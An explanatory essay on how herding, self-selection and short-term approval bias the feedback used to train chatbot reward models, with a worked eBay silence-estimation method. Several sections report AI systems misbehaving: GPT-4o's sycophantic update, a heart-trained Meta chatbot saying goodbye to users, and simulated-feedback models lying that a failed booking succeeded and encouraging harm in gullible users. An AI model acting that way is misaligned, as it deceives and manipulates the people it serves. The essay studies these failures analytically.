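These experiments added one vote and did not intervene again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), tested what happens when people can see what everyone before them chose. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

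Downloads were more concentrated on a few hits in every world with visible counts than among listeners who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied more between these worlds than between separate groups of independent listeners. Songs that did best among independent listeners rarely flopped and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any other result was possible.

Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. This made the counts more prominent and also put popular songs at the top, so the experiment combined social influence with visibility, much as Reddit does. In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a random arrangement, and the download counts alone made success less predictable.

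Two equally good answers can end up with very different numbers of votes if voters follow earlier votes. In a simple model, each answer starts with one vote, and each new voter chooses an answer with a probability equal to its current share of the votes. After ten more votes, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so one of the answers wins at least nine of the ten votes 36% of the time. If each voter tossed a coin instead, that would happen only 2% of the time. Real voters don't follow earlier votes this closely, but a big lead is weaker evidence of quality when voters could see the earlier votes.

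Early luck can also be overcome. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity and showed new visitors the false figures. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

More votes help less than one might expect. Sterner describes social influence as a correlation between the errors in successive ratings, whereas the errors in ordinary noise are unrelated and average out. If the errors in any two of n ratings have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as precise as the average of

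$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ratings. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred ratings are worth about nine independent ones, and even a million are worth fewer than ten.

### Buttons that nobody else can see

Herding can happen only if people see earlier ratings before they give their own. Sites can prevent it by hiding reviews until both sides have written theirs, or by sending reviewers to a page that doesn't show scores. The retailers that Askalidis and Malthouse studied sent the customers they emailed to such a page.

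Button feedback on chatbots is private, and annotators normally see a prompt and some responses but not their colleagues' ratings. Most of the feedback that developers collect themselves should therefore be free of direct herding. Herding could appear if a chatbot showed users how many likes a response had, or if annotators discussed their answers before submitting them.

### How up-votes become preference pairs

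Herding can still affect a reward model trained on votes from public forums. Users vote on replies to each other's questions on Reddit and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. When two replies to the same question have different scores, they look like a free pairwise comparison.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used Stack Exchange votes to pre-train preference models. They scored each answer as log₂(1 + up-votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the person who asked had accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. One up-vote gives a score of 1, seven give 3, and both 100 and 120 give 7. This scoring removes modest differences between popular answers, which can easily arise when early votes attract later ones, but it keeps the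 difference between no votes and one.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), last updated in 2023, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them. The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment came later and so had less time to collect votes.

Suppose 1,000 people see an early comment and 5% vote it up, while 400 see a later one and 10% vote it up. The early comment wins by 50 votes to 40, although readers were twice as likely to vote for the later one. The timing rule drops this pair. If 15% of readers had voted for the later comment, it would have won by 60 to 50, and the rule would have kept the pair with the right label. But the rule also drops every pair in which the early comment was ahead because it was better.

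The preferred comment in SHP is thus never the earlier one. If late comments generally differ from early ones, for example by correcting what others have written, a reward model could learn to favour that trait whether or not readers valued it. The rule also assumes that older comments get more exposure, but more people may see a late comment that climbs to the top of a thread than the older ones below it.

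The rule does not remove herding either, since a late comment can still benefit if its first reader happens to vote it up. The dataset's page warns about this, citing Muchnik and colleagues, and says that models trained on SHP may not predict what people would choose if they voted without seeing the scores.

The vote experiments give a rough idea of how large a lead early votes can create. On the news site, one early up-vote produced a lead of about 25%. On Reddit, an early down-vote cut a comment's score by 37%, which would leave an equally good rival with 1.6 times as many points. SHP's makers suggest training only on pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score, which would exclude leads of both sizes. This protection is only partial because these figures are averages, and luck can matter much more in a single thread.

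They recommend the stricter cut-off because it made a model more accurate on test pairs, except those with very large leads. But the test pairs came from the same public votes, so a model that had learned what attracts votes on Reddit would also do well on them. The test therefore can't show whether the cut-off removed any herding.

The largest recent dataset of this kind has no timing rule. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. The team subtracted down-votes from up-votes, counted acceptance by the asker as one more up-vote, and paired answers whose totals differed. Most replies had fewer than ten up-votes and many had none, so in many pairs a single early vote could decide the label.

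The Qwen team also trained separate models on small and large vote leads. On human choices from Arena, a model trained on leads of one or two votes was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one trained on leads of 11 or more. Training on large leads gave a higher score on RewardBench (85.2% against 79.9%) but a lower one on a similar test, RM-Bench (71.1% against 75.2%). If people voted independently, a large lead should be much better evidence than a small one. Herding could explain why it isn't, since later votes would mostly repeat earlier ones. But popular questions also get more votes on every answer, which produces large leads without any strong preference.

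Despite these problems, the votes clearly carry information. As the training data grew, the largest WorldPM model, with 72 billion parameters, got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on mathematics and coding problems. Language models had written those answers and no forum user had voted on them, so a model that had learned only which replies received votes by luck couldn't have improved this way. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that those tests reward long or heavily formatted answers, which their model gradually learned to favour less.

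A model trained only on votes can also fail to catch obviously bad answers. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), one trained on Stack Exchange up-votes scored well-supported answers from a language model below irrelevant answers to related questions. Forum votes compare replies that people wrote to the same question, so they give a model little practice at spotting an answer to a different one. That probably explains the result better than herding does.

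Researchers still use vote data. The Qwen team started a reward model from WorldPM in its own training and reported gains of 4% to 8% on internal tests. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) included the 72-billion-parameter version of WorldPM in a pool of 27 public models. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes on Stack Overflow answers, short stories and Reddit jokes. They check for features that reflect something outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish enough to show how much of their data comes from forum votes.

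*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) also presents a statistical correction. It estimates the effects of position and herding on helpfulness votes together, whereas earlier methods handled one or the other. One of those earlier methods, the Chinese Voting Process, relies on the order in which votes arrived, so it can't be used on a dataset that stores only final scores.

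### Agreement among annotators who work alone

Annotators can also give similar answers without seeing each other's, partly because of how developers choose them. A developer can compare applicants' answers with reference labels supplied by its own researchers or other experts, and hire the people whose answers match. OpenAI included such a check when it screened annotators for InstructGPT. Screening leaves out people who judge differently, so the remaining group agrees more than the applicants did, even though no one has changed their mind.

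Paying annotators for agreement can change what they report, even when they haven't seen each other's ratings. Suppose an annotator prefers the shorter of two responses but expects each of three colleagues to have a 70% chance of choosing the longer one. If the annotator gets a bonus for matching the majority of those colleagues, an honest answer earns it 22% of the time, while choosing the longer response earns it 78% of the time.

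The reward model then learns an exaggerated preference. If 70% of annotators really prefer the longer response, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.85 points. If half of the remaining 30% switch to the common answer, 85% now choose the longer response and its lead roughly doubles to 1.73 points. Nvidia discards the work of annotators who consistently disagree with the others, which creates a similar but weaker incentive, because occasional disagreement isn't penalized.

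Some annotators don't read the responses at all, and agreement checks can catch them. On a test of 50 pairs with reference labels and a pass mark of 33, someone who clicks at random passes less than 2% of the time, while a careful annotator who agrees with the reference on 80% of pairs passes more than 99% of the time. Few other checks are as inexpensive or as hard to fool. However, a careful annotator with unusual tastes who agrees with the reference on 60% of pairs would fail about three times out of four, and the test can't distinguish that person from a somewhat careless one.

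Developers can avoid much of this harm by using test pairs with clear answers, such as a correct calculation and a wrong one. Raters then have to read carefully to match the reference, but they don't need conventional taste. Developers could still collect several judgments on matters of taste, but without tying anyone's pay or job to agreement with the majority.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence in favour of strict quality control. When they adjusted their tests for length and formatting, results barely changed on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 but changed considerably on Arena votes and GPT-4 labels. They suggest that careful annotation made HelpSteer2 less sensitive to surface style. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the agreement checks, because HelpSteer2 also had trained annotators and detailed guidelines.

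Shared guidelines make ratings more alike even if nobody checks for agreement. If the instructions require medical answers to recommend seeing a doctor, even annotators who find that advice tiresome will mark down answers without it. They are doing what the developer asked, and the developer makes a mistake only by later treating their agreement as proof that users want the advice. Training by a supplier can have the same effect, as may have happened in HelpSteer3-Preference, where one company's annotators judged more boldly than another's.

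Showing annotators a model's suggestions is closer to herding, because they see another judgment before giving their own. A developer might display a model's critique of each response, or its suggested label, to save time or help people find errors. Unlike a public score, a suggestion doesn't get stronger as more people follow it. But every annotator sees the same one, so a mistake in it can affect all their ratings.

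Suppose each annotator working alone picks the better response 75% of the time, and the suggested label is also right 75% of the time. Suppose also that when the suggestion is on screen, each annotator copies it in 40% of cases and judges independently in the rest.

| | Without suggestion | With suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 75% | 75% |
| Two annotators agree | 62.5% | 68.5% |
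| Majority of three is right | 84% | 81% |

The annotators agree more often, which looks like better data, but their majority label is less accurate because they now make the same mistakes. A more accurate suggestion changes the result. If it were right 90% of the time, each annotator would be right 81% of the time, up from 75%. Suggestions are therefore most useful for errors that a model spots more reliably than people do. On questions of taste, using them risks training a new reward model on an older model's preferences.

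A developer could measure this influence the way the news-site experiment measured the influence of a vote. It would show annotators the same pair of responses, A and B, and randomly assign each annotator to see a label favouring one or the other. If 60% of those who see the label favouring A choose A, and 45% of those who see the label favouring B choose A, the label has changed A's share by 15 percentage points. Written critiques need a further check, because a critique may change someone's mind by pointing out a real error. Including pairs with a known right answer would show whether annotators follow critiques only when the critiques are correct.

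## What a model learns from volunteered feedback

A shopper who distrusts a product's average rating can read the reviews, ask a friend or buy something else. Chatbot users can't correct for a biased reward this way, because training has already changed the model by the time they use it. Training can also turn a small bias into a large one. If a reward model scores the more cheerful of two equally good replies a tenth of a point higher, a developer who always picks the higher-scoring reply will pick the cheerful one every time.

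### Training a chatbot to win hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta tried this on a live product. They chose hearts as their signal because hearts are clearly positive, common enough to collect in bulk, and associated with people coming back. Among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These figures account for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but they don't show that getting more hearts makes people stay, because someone who already likes a chatbot will probably both press the heart and return.

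To train the reward model, the team raised the share of hearts in the data from 0.1% to 10%. This multiplies every message's odds of a heart by about 111, so it shouldn't change which replies score higher.

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's open model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward learned from annotators and 0.3 on a safety reward. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

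| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is clearly real, though it amounts to 280 more hearts in a million replies. The 9.7% figure is less certain, and the true increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

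Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so the 4% and 16% falls that Han and colleagues report mean little as percentages. The larger fall was from 1.53 to 1.28. If two replies differed by that much, the formula predicts that annotators would choose the better one 56% of the time, so the loss was modest.

### More goodbyes and fewer questions

The two versions trained on hearts wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions were also more likely to end conversations, saying "bye" more often and asking about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. When one user returned to an old conversation with a greeting,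 the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. Another user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time.

The extra goodbyes explain little of the 28%. If they were twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. The warmer tone probably explains more of it, but shorter conversations could also contribute, because the researchers counted hearts per prompt. Suppose one conversation in 100 ends with a heart and conversations average ten replies, so the heart rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot asks fewer questions and the average falls to eight replies, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, with the same number of hearts. Counting hearts per conversation would avoid the problem.

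By contrast, the heart model gave some valid refusals low scores, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down, even when the refusal is right. The researchers tried to filter out the examples responsible, but this helped only marginally, so they kept the data and relied on the safety reward to offset the low scores. The heart model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for improving tone.

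One suggestion is to reward hearts only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score. When the two are combined in a weighted sum, enough hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. With a minimum helpfulness score, a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would earn no reward for hearts, however many it was likely to get.

### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

Before running these tests, Han and colleagues checked the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They used it to score each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live tests. The correlation was 0.95. They conclude that hearts are a solid proxy for user satisfaction and that the score can help decide which models to release.

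The correlation is good evidence that the reward model predicts hearts, but nobody measured user satisfaction. A chattier version could get more hearts while satisfying fewer users, just as farewells can get more likes than better factual answers. Even if the reward model predicted perfectly how often that version gets hearts, a developer who trusted the score would release the worse version.

The link with retention doesn't close this gap. The 28% increase raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, while the 8% higher odds of returning were associated with a difference of ten percentage points in heart rate. Even if hearts caused people to return, a 0.028-point increase would raise the odds by about 0.02%.

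Nobody had trained those ten earlier versions to win hearts, either. In models without that training, warmth may go along with other good qualities, but training for hearts can increase the warmth alone. The reward model still predicted hearts fairly well after training, even though the chatbot ended up saying goodbye to people who had just said hello. The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions trained on hearts, and their actual heart rates rose by 9.7% and 28%.

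### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a candid answer leads a flattering one by 0.4 points of total reward, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.15. A developer who tests the changes one at a time will still find the candid answer ahead by 0.25 points, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

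We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and doesn't say how much weight the ratings carried. It also says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, and later evidence makes that plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of seven percentage points.

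The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the trial included several candidate versions. Users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

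OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against favourable numbers, and it relied on the numbers. Some of those numbers could not have revealed the problem, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward and also used them to judge the trial. If a model has learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people, a rise in thumbs-ups can't show that anything is wrong.

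The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately, and one who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" got the reply that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic, so the previous version wasn't a clean baseline.

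OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let interested users try a model early. Those users' comments could reveal faults, but because they too would be volunteers, self-selection would still bias their average opinion.

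### Approval that misleads even when everyone rates

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have two problems, and better sampling can fix only the first. Self-selection makes the ratings reflect some users and conversations more than others. People also usually rate an answer before they know how it turned out, so their short-term approval can mislead even if every user rates every answer honestly.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether to quit their jobs and open a bakery, and all of them rate the reply.

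| | Thumbs-up on the day | Still glad of the advice a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply | 90% | 40% |
| Candid reply | 70% | 65% |

If only some of them had rated it, the figure might have been 80% or 95% instead of 90%. A perfect correction would bring it back to 90%, but a developer who trained on the corrected figure would still get a model that flatters people.

The HH trial suggests that selection was not the whole problem at OpenAI. A company can log daily returns for everyone in a trial, including people who never rate a response, and returns also favoured HH. The complaints after the release came from the most vocal users, so they are weaker evidence of what most people thought. But the case against HH doesn't depend on most users disliking it, because an assistant that validates a user's doubts and urges impulsive action can do harm while remaining popular. Claude's users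 also gave above-average approval to conversations that risked distorting their judgment.

Approval can also rise while a conversation gets less useful. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In simulated conversations, they picked the replies most likely to make the user agree and least likely to make the user disagree. The predicted chance that the user would return rose by one percentage point. Signs of distress fell, but users also wrote about three fewer words per message. Zhu and colleagues conclude that signs of distress fell because users were disclosing less, not because they felt better. This happened without anyone pressing a feedback button, though real users might react differently from simulated ones.

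In other cases users approve because they can't see what the model did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-style feedback from simulated users. In one task the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. Even if every user gave an honest rating, the ratings would reward the same lie if users gave them before discovering that they had no booking.

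The same experiments show why giving each group of users its correct weight isn't enough. In a therapy setting, some simulated users were gullible and gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving well with the others. If a model had to treat everyone alike, it would get better ratings by giving the sound advice that 98% of users reward, but a model that can tell users apart can get good ratings from both groups. A perfectly representative sample therefore wouldn't stop it from harming the 2%.

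The simulated feedback was deliberately easy to exploit, and the results don't show how often this happens in real products. But Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's remedy.

### Annotators also prefer some sycophantic answers

Annotators have to rate every pair they are given, so their ratings can be used to check what remains without self-selection. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked at 15,000 comparisons crowd-workers had made for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label the responses for 23 features, such as being truthful, being assertive or matching the user's beliefs, and then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the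 best predictors of which response was chosen. But each feature changed the chance of being chosen by only about six percentage points at most, and truthfulness also helped.

For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowd-workers judged each pair of answers, one of which explained the mistake while the other agreed with it. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

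The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had told a model to deceive people and kept the best of 4,096 attempts for each misconception. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people fall for ordinary flattery. The crowd-workers weren't being flattered either, because the mistaken belief belonged to an imaginary user. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and they chose wrong answers because they couldn't tell that the answers were wrong. A representative sample of the public would often make the same mistake, so better sampling alone would not remove sycophancy. Raters would also need expertise, or the time and tools to check answers.

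It still matters who rates and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how much responses agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. Anthropic's set, HH-RLHF, came from crowd-workers playing the part of users. The Arena set came from visitors who voted on replies to their own messages. Community Alignment, which researchers designed to study differences in values, came from annotators in five countries. The table shows how often people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

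| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is deserved, because users who are right should be told so. This weakens the claim that annotators teach models to flatter. The bottom row is more troubling, because when users made a wrong moral or personal claim, Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while the paid annotators barely favoured it or slightly favoured disagreement. People may enjoy being told they are in the right more than seeing someone else told so. But the three sets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison can't show whether that explains the difference.

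Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. Both might reduce sycophancy, although they examined only the labels and didn't train a model on them.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't guarantee an improvement. The same researchers had Claude write grading criteria for qualities such as supportiveness, and the criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that validated the user's views. Without using human raters, they then trained a small model on criteria for 20 such qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to cause problems. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, modestly more than the 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite qualities.

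### The case for listening to users

Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. Annotators also have to guess at things the user knows, such as whether a recipe suited the children or a joke would offend a colleague. Meta's chatbot without a heart reward had learned helpfulness from annotators, and users responded to warmer replies than it gave. Giving hearts a weight of 0.1 in the reward raised the number of hearts by nearly a tenth and hardly lowered the helpfulness score. But even that version said "bye" almost three times as often, so some of the gain may not have been worthwhile.

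A model can also learn to compare responses from single ratings. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these separate labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better response than one trained on the pairs. This shows that using thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels instead of comparisons loses little accuracy. The experiment did not test the effect of self-selection, because paid annotators had judged every response in the data.

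Users are also good at finding faults that a company hasn't thought to test for. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery within a weekend, after the company's evaluations had missed it. A complaint can be correct even if it comes from an atypical user, but someone has to read it and check. A reward based on thumbs ratings changes the model without anyone checking whether the users were right.

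Volunteered feedback plays a smaller part in a later paper from Meta, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would carry on chatting within ten minutes. They ended up using only the predictions for thumbs-up and for carrying on, and only to help select responses as training examples. Comparisons by trained annotators supplied the main reward, because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Users still influenced the training, since many of the conversations the annotators judged came from the live product.

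Relying on annotators solved the problem of who rates, but not what they should rate for. Nie and colleagues asked them which response was more engaging, and judged success by how often and how much people used the characters. The best versions increased frequency of use by up to 8.8% and amount of use by up to 19.4%. Over-optimisation still occurred. In one version, the reward model scored the new responses above the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from users but only 43.7% on internal prompts, and the amount of use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

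## Estimating what silent users would have said

A developer can begin by assuming nothing about the users who stayed silent. Suppose a share u of all responses gets a thumbs-up, a share d gets a thumbs-down, and everyone who rates does so honestly. If every silent user was dissatisfied, the true share of satisfied users, s, is just u. If every silent user was satisfied, it is 1 − d. The truth lies somewhere between:

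$$u \le s \le 1 - d$$

If 0.8% of responses get a thumbs-up and 0.2% get a thumbs-down, satisfaction could be anywhere from 0.8%, if every unrated response was unsatisfactory, to 99.8%, if every one was satisfactory. The width of this range equals the share of responses that nobody rated. Collecting more conversations doesn't narrow it, because the same share of responses will go unrated.

An assumption about who rates can narrow the range. The positivity rate here is 80%, or odds of four to one. Suppose the developer assumes that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate as satisfied ones, but at most three times as likely. The true odds are then between four and twelve to one, so satisfaction is between 80% and 92%. That precision comes entirely from the assumption. If satisfied users were in fact twice as likely to rate, satisfaction would be 67%. Every method of estimating silent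 users' opinions relies on assumptions like this one, and some are much easier to believe than others.

### Silence on eBay

The limits are more useful when most people rate. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins in 2002, when buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale. Buyers commented on 68% of the sales, and 99% of their comments were positive. They left positive comments on 67.1% of all sales and neutral or negative ones on 0.7%, so if the comments were honest, buyers were satisfied with between 67% and 99% of the sales.

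To get a single figure, Dellarocas and Wood assumed that every trader has a good, mediocre or bad experience, and then either posts the matching comment (positive, neutral or negative) or says nothing. They showed that under this assumption, if both sides can rate, only one set of satisfaction rates fits the comments. The comments wouldn't be enough to work out the true rates if traders might post any comment after any experience.

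A simplified example with two kinds of experience shows why the second rater helps. Suppose buyers praised the seller in 500 sales and complained in 50, and the sellers responded as follows.

| | Sales | Seller praises buyer | Seller complains | Seller silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer praised seller | 500 | 380 | 5 | 115 |
| Buyer complained | 50 | 16 | 6 | 28 |

Let p be the chance that a satisfied seller comments and q the chance that a dissatisfied one does. In the first row there must be 380/p satisfied sellers and 5/q dissatisfied ones, and together they make up all 500. The second row works the same way:

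$$\frac{380}{p} + \frac{5}{q} = 500 \qquad \frac{16}{p} + \frac{6}{q} = 50$$

Only p = 80% and q = 20% satisfy both equations. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the buyers' chances of commenting. The method works because sellers were less often satisfied in the sales where buyers complained. It also requires that a seller's decision to comment doesn't depend on what the buyer has posted.

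eBay did not meet that last requirement, because each trader could see the other's comment. Dellarocas and Wood therefore built a second model that also uses the timing of comments and assumes that good, mediocre and bad sales take different lengths of time to settle. They estimate that praise from the seller makes a satisfied buyer more than three times as likely to comment at any later moment, and makes a mildly dissatisfied buyer about a third as likely.

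| Buyer's experience | Share of sales, simple model | Share of sales, timing model | Chance of commenting, simple model | Chance of commenting first, timing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 81.5% | 78.9% | 82% | 68% |
| Mediocre | 17.4% | 20.4% | 2% | 3% |
| Bad | 1.1% | 0.7% | 41% | 79% |

Both models put satisfaction among eBay buyers at around 80%, far below the 99% that the comments suggest. By the simple model's figures, about 55% of the silent buyers were dissatisfied, nearly all of them mildly, compared with 18.5% of buyers overall.

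Nobody asked these buyers whether they were satisfied, so the figures depend on the honesty assumption. Dellarocas and Wood argue that it holds because most pairs of traders deal with each other only once, so neither gains much by lying. But the employers on the freelance marketplace gave generous scores to workers they wouldn't hire again, and some mildly disappointed coin collectors probably posted praise too. If they did, even 80% could be too high. The simple model's margin of error, from 78% to 84%, doesn't account for this.

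A developer can't copy the method directly, because a chatbot doesn't rate its users. Later work on eBay suggests that biased ratings can still be enough to tell good from bad. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of biased ratings to eBay's records and a survey, and found that after 25 transactions buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. Sorting sellers into types is much easier, though, than measuring how many customers each one satisfied.

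### Dividing by everyone

Dellarocas and Wood argued that eBay should show how many of a trader's sales had received no feedback. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis used the same idea to build a score called "effective percentage positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those that received no feedback.

Two sellers with 1,000 sales each can both have 99% positive ratings, one with 800 positive and eight negative, the other with 500 and five. Their effective percentages, which are positive ratings as a share of all sales, are 80% and 50%. If a share s of buyers are satisfied and satisfied buyers comment with probability a, the effective percentage equals a × s. It ranks sellers correctly as long as a is the same for all of them. In the coin auctions it would be 67.1%, and dividing that by the simple model's 82% for a brings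 back the estimate of about 81% satisfied. Even there, a was not quite the same for every seller. Buyers were less inclined to comment on experienced sellers, who would get a lower effective percentage than they deserved.

A reward model trained to separate liked responses from all the others learns the same ratio. If k out of n similar responses got a like and the model gives them all the probability p, the cross-entropy loss is

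$$-k \log p - (n-k)\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when p = k/n, the number of likes divided by the number of responses. Meta's heart model essentially estimates the effective percentage positive for each kind of message.

Silence carries far less information in a chat than on eBay. On eBay, learning that a buyer said nothing lowers the chance that the buyer was satisfied from 81.5% to about 45%. If 80% of chatbot users are satisfied, only satisfied users give hearts, and one message in a thousand gets a heart, the chance that a silent user was satisfied is 79.98%. Because one user's silence reveals almost nothing, developers have to compare how often messages get hearts across large groups of messages.

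Those comparisons are also riskier for chatbots than for eBay. A satisfied coin buyer's chance of commenting was already 82%, so it could be at most about a fifth higher for another seller. A satisfied chatbot user's chance of pressing a heart might be 0.1% for one kind of message and 1% for another, so one kind could get ten times as many hearts even if users were equally satisfied with both.

### Making rare ratings count for more

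If the developer knows how likely each response was to get a rating, inverse propensity weighting can undo the distortion. Survey statisticians developed the method, and Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought it to recommender systems, which predict what people will like from the items they chose to rate. Let yᵢ be 1 if response i satisfied the user and 0 if not, pᵢ the chance that it got a rating, and N the number of responses, rated or not. The estimate is

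$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\ \text{rated}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

A response with a 1% chance of being rated counts as 100 responses if it is rated and is left out otherwise, so its expected contribution to the sum is yᵢ.

Dividing the like rate for farewells by 4% and the like rate for factual answers by 1% was a simple case of this. Each of the 240 likes for farewells counted as 25 likes, and each of the 80 likes for factual answers counted as 100.

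The estimate depends on accurate propensities. If the developer believed that both figures were 2%, every like would count as 50, giving estimates of 12,000 satisfied users out of 10,000 for farewells and 4,000 for factual answers. The developer could at least tell from the impossible first total that something was wrong. A self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which keeps the estimated share of satisfied users between 0 and 1 and usually makes it steadier, but introduces a small bias. This version needs thumbs-down as well as thumbs-up ratings, because with thumbs-up alone it always gives 100%.

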